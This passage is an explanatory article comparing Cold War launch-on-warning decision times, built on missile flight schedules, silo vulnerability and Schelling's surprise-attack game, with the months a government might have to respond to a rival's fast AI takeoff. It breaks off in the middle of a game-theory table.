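# Launch on Warning and Missile Flight Times as an Analogy for AI Decision Windows

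## What launch on warning is and why it is compared with a fast AI takeoff

Launch on warning is a plan for nuclear retaliation in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the ability to do this during the Cold War, when each had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour and destroy its weapons on the ground. Leaders under such an attack would have minutes to decide whether the warning was real and whether to fire. Some strategists now see a similar pressure in artificial intelligence. If one country's AI systems began to improve very quickly, its rivals might have only months to respond before it was too far ahead to stop.

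### Missiles, warnings and first strikes

The two main types of long-range nuclear missile are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The United States keeps its ICBMs in silos, underground shafts that an enemy can locate in peacetime and target. Missile submarines are very hard to find at sea. Strategists call forces survivable when an enemy cannot expect to destroy them in a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, who works on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the ability to retaliate after an attack is the cornerstone of deterrence. She argued that striking first would be suicidal as long as both sides keep that ability.

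Missiles in silos are the exposed part of a nuclear force, and a government that fears losing them has two options. It can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, or it can launch on warning, firing the missiles before the enemy's warheads reach the silos. Riding out the attack means losing weapons, but it lets leaders decide how to retaliate without time pressure. Soviet defence officials saw this as its advantage, according to a collection of documents from the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that gets US records declassified.

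The term "launch under attack" has had several meanings. During the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning, as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, also used it in a narrower sense. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the posture, explained that commanders with authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and that the Command called this delayed reaction "launch under attack". In 1975 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, wanted a still stricter meaning and asked whether a president would need confirmed reports of nuclear explosions on American soil before committing the missiles.

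Warnings also differ, mainly in when they come. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack is already under way, such as a radar detecting warheads in flight. Strategic warning is intelligence that an attack, or some other dangerous shift, is being prepared. An enemy dispersing its nuclear forces would be one sign. This term is also used loosely. US Strategic Command, which now commands American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", which could come minutes, days or longer ahead. Hayes (2026), who summarised the Command's instruction on early warning, points out that analysts usually mean warning further ahead.

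A State Department memo of May 1958 shows how the time leaders have to consult depends on the kind of attack and how early it is detected. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted an agreed procedure for consulting President Eisenhower before their countries launched nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, the official who took up the problem, sorted the possible cases by how much time each would leave. If bombs were already falling, the two men could not consult at all. If electronic sensors had picked up bombers and missiles on their way, "there might be time". They would have enough time only if the attack was non-nuclear or if they had advance intelligence of a nuclear one.

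Strategic warning also creates a temptation to strike first. The US Department of Defense used to define a preemptive attack as one begun on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", and a preventive war as one begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would make things worse. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, explains that a preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, made in the belief that Egypt was about to attack. Its standard example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq, meant to keep a future danger from growing. International law allows states to preempt in self-defence if the threat is truly imminent, but it usually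 forbids preventive attack.

Launch on warning is neither of these if the warning is true, because the enemy has already fired, but launching on a false warning starts the war.

### From radar to the war plan

The idea of launch on warning came before the equipment it required. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, told the president that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles as they took off would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before losing them.

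The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network that went into service in the early 1960s, gave fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, and officials disagreed about how that time could be used. The planning board of the National Security Council had doubted that US doctrine would allow a launch based on a warning system alone. Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled if the alarm proves false. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was more confident. He told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and part of the missile force. By one account, though, he detested the idea and told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to make sure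 that enough survived.

Missiles were also becoming faster to launch. Crews had to load an early ICBM such as the Atlas with liquid propellant before it could fly. The Minuteman burned solid fuel stored inside it, so it could stand ready for years and launch almost immediately. The Strategic Air Command began installing Minutemen in Montana in the autumn of 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty, once on normal alert, could all launch in thirty seconds.

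By 1968 the Command's planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military response to a Soviet attack in which submarines exploded warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from launching. They also judged it politically unacceptable, but expected that better sensors might change minds. In the early 1970s the United States launched the Defense Support Program satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust from orbit and could give nearly thirty minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, years before the national war plan listed it as an option.

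That plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, acquired a launch-under-attack option on 1 October 1979. At first the option used only Minuteman missiles, but planners added bombers and submarine missiles during the 1980s. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, supported it as a deterrent because a Soviet general would have less reason to attack the missiles if he could not be sure of destroying them in their silos. The targeting review that Brown acted on was less favorable, calling the option an interim measure and no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

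Declared policy on launch on warning has stayed vaguer than the capability. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said that the United States should not "rely on" launch on warning in an irrevocable manner, but also that Soviet planners should be left very unsure what it would do. George W. Bush, as a candidate, called the high alert levels an unacceptable risk, and Barack Obama asked for launch under attack to play a smaller part in planning, but neither changed the posture. Less is documented about Russia's policy, though the National Security Archive interprets Vladimir Putin's 2018 remarks as a strong sign that Russia also plans to launch on warning. The Pentagon reported in late 2025 that China was moving toward launch on warning too.

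### The AI terms

The vocabulary of AI is younger and less settled. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

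An intelligence explosion is one way AI could go from roughly human level to superintelligence. AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research faster, and progress accelerates. In a fast takeoff, the transition to superintelligence takes months instead of years or decades, whatever the cause. The two terms are often used together, but an intelligence explosion could happen without a fast takeoff, because research that speeds itself up might still run short of chips or electricity and need years to reach superintelligence.

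Strategists usually worry that a state with a few months' head start in AI would come out of a fast takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" in much the same sense.

None of this has to happen, and the speed in particular is disputed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the case that even an intelligence explosion in the United States, though rapid by historical standards, would probably be slow enough for China to notice and respond. For the comparison with launch on warning to hold, responding in time would have to be difficult but need not be impossible.

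### The comparison, and who makes it

In the strongest version of the comparison, a government learns of a danger that has not yet arrived, and it can still respond but will soon lose the ability to. In the nuclear case, its satellites have detected missiles rising. Its own missiles are still in their silos, but the incoming warheads would destroy the silos within half an hour. In the AI case, its intelligence services report that a rival's systems have taken over most of the rival's own AI research and are improving by the month. The rival's data centres are still open to sabotage, and its leaders still have reason to bargain. Within months, however, a superintelligence in the rival's hands might close the data centres to attack or find ways to neutralise the government's weapons, and after that the government's threats would carry little weight. In both cases there is pressure to act on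 the warning, because a leader who waits for certainty may get it too late to respond.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that puts people in roughly this position. Participants play advisers to the US president. They receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months, and they have to recommend what to do.

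Writers on AI borrow ideas from the nuclear age, but few draw the parallel with launch on warning. Hendrycks and colleagues model a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to launch on warning when they describe rivals tempted to act while they still can.

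*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the superpower rivalry. Its strategy is to make the United States resilient enough to come through the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes. The strategy is explicitly not meant to win the AGI race or slow it. "Rideout" is the nuclear planners' word for the alternative to launching on warning. Karl Mueller was also lead author on *Striking First*, so he already knew the distinction between preemption and prevention.

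Other papers borrow less specific ideas from the nuclear era. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the game theory that developed alongside nuclear weapons. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Later versions add repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. An OpenAI paper on international security makes only a broad historical comparison, suggesting that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest analogue.

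The shortage of time that distinguishes launch on warning appears most directly in Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy. According to the summary, a very fast takeoff could leave adversaries less time to adapt and open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr worries about the point at which the United States or China comes to believe the other is on the verge of superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

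Mazarr's choice of word matters because the two acts respond to different things. A president who launches on warning is responding to an attack that appears to have begun. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project is responding to a forecast of what the rival will be able to do, and may never choose to do. Under RAND's definitions, such sabotage is prevention, which makes it closer to the strike on the Osirak reactor than to launch on warning. Any similarity must therefore lie in the situation of the person deciding, and four features of that situation can be compared.

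- **The time available.** What counts is the decision window, the time left for a decision after subtracting what detection, confirmation and execution use up. Half an hour of missile flight leaves far less than half an hour to think, and months of AI takeoff would shrink in the same way.
- **The cost of waiting.** Carter's officials disliked launch under attack partly because it could force a president into a "use or lose" choice. This use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to act now because the means of acting may be gone later. It damages crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears war.
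- **The reliability of the warning.** A radar or satellite looks for a physical event. A warning about AI would have to rest on evidence of what a rival's systems can do and how fast they are improving.
- **The remedies.** Nuclear planners can put weapons where an enemy cannot destroy them, or de-alert them, which means making reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch. An AI race would need its own ways of making it safe to wait.

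## The time available: minutes of missile flight and months of AI takeoff

A Russian ICBM takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Sensors, staff officers and launch crews would use up most of that time, leaving the president six or seven minutes to decide how to respond. A fast AI takeoff would give leaders months, but intelligence agencies and governments work far more slowly than missile crews, so a leader could still run out of time. Whether that would happen depends, as in the missile case, on how much time is left after these institutions have done their work.

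### Where the half hour goes

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes the American procedure minute by minute, assuming an attack by Russian ICBMs alone. Within a minute of launch, American satellites detect the missiles and alert early-warning teams at several command posts. By the fourth minute, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles are heading for North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers have five minutes to reach the president and get senior advisers onto a conference call. Even in exercises, some advisers fail to join in time, and those who join speak only if the president asks for their views. In the tenth minute, a duty officer in the Pentagon's war room, who may be a colonel, briefs the president on the threat and the options, including how many Russian civilians each would kill, and recommends an option.

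The president can then deliberate until the seventeenth minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The early-warning teams use the data to confirm the attack and update their predictions of where the warheads will fall.

Once the president has chosen, the war room checks his or her identity against a code, writes the launch order (about half the length of a tweet) and transmits it by the twentieth minute. Missile crews check the order, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by the twenty-second. The ICBMs then leave their silos in a staggered five-minute salvo. The last ones launch at minute 27, when the first Russian warheads could land.

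Everything up to the end of the briefing therefore takes ten minutes, and everything from the president's order to the last launch takes another ten. The decision window is what remains of the 27 minutes before the first impact:

27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes

Blair summarizes the decision time as "roughly six minutes", and Reagan gave the same figure. In *Launch on Warning*, Burr (2001) estimates that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide in one false alarm.

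A president who wants radar confirmation before deciding may have only two of the seven minutes left, because the confirmation may not arrive until minute 15. The early-warning teams have three minutes for their assessment, but they took eight in two false alarms. Because the rest of the schedule has no slack, a five-minute overrun would use up most of the president's time.

RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision, according to the National Security Archive. Blair allows ten minutes for this last part of the sequence, but he counts until the last missile of the salvo has left its silo, which may explain the difference. If seven minutes is right, the president could wait until minute 20 and would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. Faster crews and missiles give a president more time, just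 as a longer flight would.

Presidents have disliked the arrangement. Blair writes that Obama thought it crazy to make a president decide so hastily on incomplete information. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said the military had built a system that drove the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair also describes an exercise in which Carter took part. According to a general who stood next to him, Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed that the Soviets would fire everything they had held back. Critics in Carter's administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but objected that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

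### Later warnings and shorter flights

The radars of the 1960s detected an ICBM halfway through its flight, which left fifteen minutes' warning. On Blair's schedule, officers would need nine minutes to assess the warning, then reach and brief the president, and the launch would take ten more. That adds up to nineteen minutes, four more than were available, with no time for the president to decide. Burr notes that the liquid-fuelled missiles of the time could take up to fifteen minutes to launch, which would have used all of the warning time. He doubts McNamara's claim that fifteen minutes was enough, because crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if they had already fuelled it.

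Satellites later detected missiles in the first minute of flight instead of the fifteenth. Blair thinks launch on warning became feasible only then, although the missiles' flight time had not changed.

A submarine can shorten the flight by moving closer. Blair gives ten to fifteen minutes for missiles from submarines at sea, and says that a launch from the old Soviet patrol areas west of Bermuda would cut the half-hour flight time in half. The steps before and after the president's decision take twenty minutes on the ICBM schedule, so a fifteen-minute flight would leave the Americans five minutes short, and a ten-minute flight ten minutes short. They could hurry some steps, but Blair thinks that missiles fired from just off the coast would rule out launch on warning. Cruise missiles, which fly low and are hard to detect, might give no warning before they destroyed Washington. In an attack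 from the Atlantic, the deadline may be the president's death rather than the loss of the silos, since a missile would reach Washington well before it could reach Montana.

Soviet leaders faced a similar problem with the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that the United States deployed in West Germany from 1983. Its range of about 1,800 kilometres implies a flight time of roughly ten minutes at full range. Western commanders in Europe had been thinking about such short intervals for decades. In 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted a proposed force of medium-range missiles to be "ready to react two to five minutes after warning". Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned why the force needed to react instantly if it could also survive an attack, as Norstad wanted.

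### The same sum for an AI takeoff

In the AI case the clock would start when a rival's systems began to speed up their own improvement. The rival would probably not announce it. Intelligence agencies would have to notice that something had changed, and then make sure that they had not misread a bluff or an ordinary advance. Leaders would have to make up their minds. Whatever they chose, whether sabotage, negotiation or a crash programme of their own, would take time to carry out, and the clock would stop at the point after which it no longer worked. If T is the time from the start of the takeoff to that point, then

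decision window = T − (detection + confirmation + action)

and leaders have enough time only if the window is longer than their deliberations.

The nuclear calculation is simpler because a warhead that lands on a silo rules out every use of the missile inside at the same moment. In the AI case, different responses would expire at different times. A rival might protect its data centres against sabotage while it still had good reason to bargain, and a country could keep strengthening its own defences after it had lost the chance to sabotage or bargain. Each response would have its own T, and every T would be shorter if the takeoff were faster.

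### How fast a takeoff could be

The shortest estimates are for a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms, data and code while the supply of chips stays the same. Software progress can be faster because a developer can use an improved system almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do all of the software research could set off a runaway loop of improvement.

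The most prominent recent estimate comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They start from the fact that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. A growing workforce of AI researchers would speed progress up, and the growing difficulty of the problems would slow it down. They express the balance between the two as a number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI has taken over the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

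Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from past progress in three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The total progress over those eighteen months depends on how the pace rises, but a simple calculation that starts from today's pace gives four to six years' worth.

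Forethought's own forecast is about the same size. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both figures count only software improvements, so growth in the chip supply would add to them. To show what a very large explosion might look like, they describe a developer that starts with 30,000 top-expert-level AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and ends with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

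The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Tom Davidson worked on both, and Daniel Eth, his co-author on the earlier Forethought report, is also among the 22. Both estimates also assume that no bottleneck appears, and there are several possible ones.

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If each round of AI improving AI needed a new training run, only about four rounds would fit in a year. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it, and they can make training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help. The need to test new ideas by running experiments on chips raises a more serious doubt. The limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody has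 established whether they must. AI systems might also lack data in fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow, or might be unable to do some tasks that the rest of the research depends on.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time needed to build each generation of AI limits how fast capability can grow. The equations economists usually use to model an intelligence explosion treat growth as continuous, and if it is faster than exponential, capability goes to infinity on a definite date. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because one system has to help build the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time is three months, a year contains four steps, each of which adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite however large the steps are.

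Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who modelled the process in 1985. AI researchers work to double the speed of the chips they run on, so each success makes them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point the model has produced infinitely many doublings. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum would grow without limit and capability would not reach infinity by any fixed date, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

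Ord does not think generation times can fall close to zero. AI systems might redesign the software scaffold around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making lithography would take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would soon run out. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortened generation times, become a very fast but steady exponential once they could shrink no further, and finally level off. A government with only months to act would find it hardest to plan while generations were getting shorter, because analysts who relied on the last quarter's pace would underestimate the next quarter's.

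All of this describes what would happen once AI systems could drive the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how strongly algorithms respond to extra research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. They put this at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. They do not know this number, but it would have to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent.

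Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough check using two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By their estimate, the AI takeoff has not started, but they think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

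Forecasts of when takeoff might start vary widely. In the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8 percent.

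Many researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether one is possible and when it might happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys the critics. Some think proponents assume rapidly accelerating growth without showing why it should happen, while others expect diminishing returns or physical limits to stop self-improvement early.

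A rival would also have longer to respond if the takeoff depended on economic growth to fund research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two loops that reinforce each other. In one, research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research. A takeoff that needed the economic loop would have to wait for companies to earn money and build things with it.

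### How far ahead the United States is

A head start of a few months matters more when progress is fast. The best recent indication of the American lead over China comes from comparing open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by four months, a finding that Chan and colleagues cite. The strongest closed models are American and many of the strongest open ones are Chinese, so the lag gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. It is a weak measure because Chinese companies may have better systems that they have not released, as American companies do. It also leaves out the number of chips on each side, which would limit how many AI researchers each could run.

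A four-month lead is short at today's pace, but if the leader's progress sped up tenfold, a rival following the same path four months later would be behind by forty months of progress at today's pace. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improving AI, since a wider gap makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. The calculation assumes that the rival could not catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work.

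### From better AI to military power

Even with superintelligent software, a country would still have to design, test and manufacture the equipment for a new missile defence or a new way to find submarines, and train people to use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which those capabilities change the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually think the two will move together, while those who expect a rapid one think progress inside the laboratories could get far ahead of any visible effects outside them.

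There are good reasons to expect diffusion to be slow. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems generally superior to people might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains, and companies must comply with regulations. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas such as software and mathematics than in messier ones.

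The history of missile warning shows how long a military system can take to deploy even when people already understand the idea behind it. The first warning satellites entered service more than a decade after Wiesner briefed Eisenhower. In August 1962 McNamara decided not to deploy the satellites the Air Force wanted because he thought they were too expensive and duplicated other warning systems, and it took several more years for senior officials to believe that the satellites could work. A superintelligent engineer might have shortened the technical work, but part of the delay came from officials arguing over whether the system was worth having.

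If a decisive strategic advantage required new weapons on that scale, a rival would have years after the takeoff to respond. Cyberattack is the main exception, because it needs no factory. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and they use cyberspace as their example. Building a missile defence could therefore take years after the takeoff, while an attack on a rival's computer networks could come very soon. A rival that feared a cyberattack would have to plan for the shorter deadline.

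### An invented example

No one has measured how long the steps of a response to an AI takeoff would take, so the numbers here are invented to show how the steps add up. Suppose intelligence agencies need three months to detect a takeoff and two to confirm it. Leaders then take two months to decide on a response, which takes three months to carry out. The whole sequence lasts ten months.

If the response still works a year after the takeoff begins, the government finishes with two months to spare. If it works for only six months, the government finishes four months too late. Detection, confirmation and action take eight months in total, which leaves a decision window of four months in the longer case. In the shorter case, the government would be two months late even if its leaders decided instantly.

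The government's slowness is as much of a problem as the speed of the takeoff. If its agencies could cut detection and confirmation from five months to two, the sequence would take seven months, within a month of fitting the shorter window.

### Months against minutes

Urgency depends on the ratio between the time available and the time needed, so a six-month deadline can be as tight as a fifteen-minute one. In the invented six-month takeoff, the steps other than the decision need eight months, a third more than is available. In the submarine attack, those steps need twenty minutes and only fifteen are available, again a third more. The twelve-month takeoff is more like the ICBM attack. It leaves a third of the total time for deciding, and the ICBM attack leaves about a quarter.

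The ratio doesn't show what people can do with the time. In seven minutes, a president can hear one briefing, look at a few prepared options and perhaps question an adviser who is on the call. In four months, a president could have a second group of analysts review the evidence, compare it with allied intelligence, consult Congress and ask the rival government for an explanation. There would also be time to try easily reversed measures first and wait for the result. Analysts might correct a mistaken first-week assessment by the twelfth week, but a mistaken launch order goes out within three minutes and nobody can recall the missiles.

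Long deadlines are also risky, because governments may feel no hurry until most of the time has gone. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. That would shorten the time needed to respond, much as checklists and solid-fuel missiles did for launch on warning. But preparation could go too far. Officers prepared so much of the nuclear response in advance that, in Blair's view, launch on warning turns the people who carry it out into "virtual automatons". An AI plan would not need to go that far, because deliberation would be only one of several slow steps and preparation could shorten the others.

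### A deadline that may not exist

Once a ballistic missile's engines have burned out, its speed and direction determine when it will land, and American computers predict the impact from satellite and radar data. Newer warheads that can manoeuvre make the target harder to predict, but they still arrive within half an hour. The president may doubt that the missiles are real, but if they are, there is little doubt about when they will hit.

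No comparable calculation exists for AI. Ord shows that nobody can tell from a finite run of results whether a process will explode, since the answer depends on how it behaves later. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would look alarming, but even if that pattern continued forever, capability would not become infinite on any date. Progress might also stop well short of superintelligence if data or computing power ran out. Even a correct forecast of capability would not establish a deadline, because the rival's advantage might never become decisive, or the rival might never choose to use it. A government that acted to beat the deadline could therefore start a conflict to prevent something that would never have happened.

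The two budgets, with Blair's timeline for the missiles and the invented figures for AI, compare as follows.

| | Attack by Russian ICBMs | AI takeoff (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Missiles leave the ground | A rival's AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement |
| Deadline | First warheads could land, at minute 27 | The chosen response stops working, at month 12 or month 6 |
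| Detection | 1 minute | 3 months |
| Confirmation | 3 minutes for the first assessment; radar data follow while the president deliberates | 2 months |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 6 minutes | Part of the 2 months for deciding |
| Carrying out the decision | 10 minutes | 3 months |
| Decision window | 7 minutes | 4 months, or 2 months less than nothing |
| Time the decision takes | Whatever the window allows | 2 months |
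| Result | No margin | 2 months to spare, or 4 months too late |
| Basis of the deadline | Calculation from the flight path | Disputed forecasts; there may be no deadline |

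## Why missiles that can be destroyed on the ground create pressure to launch

The president has only seven minutes because the missiles in the silos might not survive the attack. If they were sure to survive, the president could wait a day to retaliate. But the enemy knows where the silos are, so each missile's survival depends on thick concrete and on the enemy's warheads missing. By 1971, according to the National Security Archive, officials on a National Security Council committee agreed that the Soviet Union had the means to destroy the Minuteman force and disagreed only about when the danger would arrive. The Pentagon expected it by the mid-1970s, and the intelligence agencies expected it later.

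### The arithmetic of silos

Drell and von Hippel (1976) counted 1,000 Minutemen in the American force, including 550 of the newer Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. The extra warheads made the missile more powerful but also a more valuable target. An interviewee in the archive of WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, recalled charts that Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, used to show in the late 1970s. Nitze estimated that two Soviet warheads could destroy a Minuteman with high reliability. Using two warheads to destroy a missile that carries only one is a poor trade for the attacker, but the same two could destroy three warheads on a Minuteman III or ten on the planned MX missile. The interviewee called this "self-induced vulnerability", because the Americans had chosen to put so many warheads on so few launchers.

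Only the side that fires first benefits from this trade. The owner of the silos therefore has a reason to fire as soon as an attack seems to be under way, since the missiles will be useless half an hour later. This is the use-it-or-lose-it pressure behind launch on warning. A leader who expects an attack has the same reason to fire before it begins, which would be a preemptive attack.

### Forces that can strike second

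Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, described the problem in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), before either superpower had many missiles. He argued that an attacker is deterred only by the weapons that would survive the attack, and that very few might survive. Most Western commentators of the time believed that all-out war was very unlikely because nuclear weapons on both sides had made it suicidal. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

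Costs favoured the attacker too. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while an ICBM that could destroy the squadron on the ground might cost $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter thought the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one or better.

If both sides' forces were this exposed, he wrote, they would be like two gunfighters in an old Western. Each could destroy the other by shooting first, and neither could expect to survive if it waited. A force that could absorb an attack and still retaliate would remove much of the danger, because the enemy would have less reason to attack and the force's owner would have less reason to launch quickly. Wohlstetter thought the worst weapon to own was one that could strike first but could not survive an attack. The United States was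 about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of a Soviet attack, and he warned that the Soviets might take such missiles as a sign that the Americans meant to strike first.

Wohlstetter also saw that protecting a force by keeping it on alert makes an accidental war more likely. The Air Force partly addressed this risk for its bombers with the "fail-safe" procedure, under which they took off on an uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a further order to attack. Nobody can reliably recall a missile, so he expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing one, to take longer to decide, and perhaps not to fire at all.

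### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, asked whether fear alone could start a war that neither side wanted. He published the analysis as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, which gives both a reason to shoot first in self-defence.

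Schelling modeled the problem as a game in which each side can attack or wait. In one of his examples, the results for either side are as follows.

| | The other side attacks | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| This side attacks | 0 | 0.5 |
| This side waits | −0.5 | 1 |

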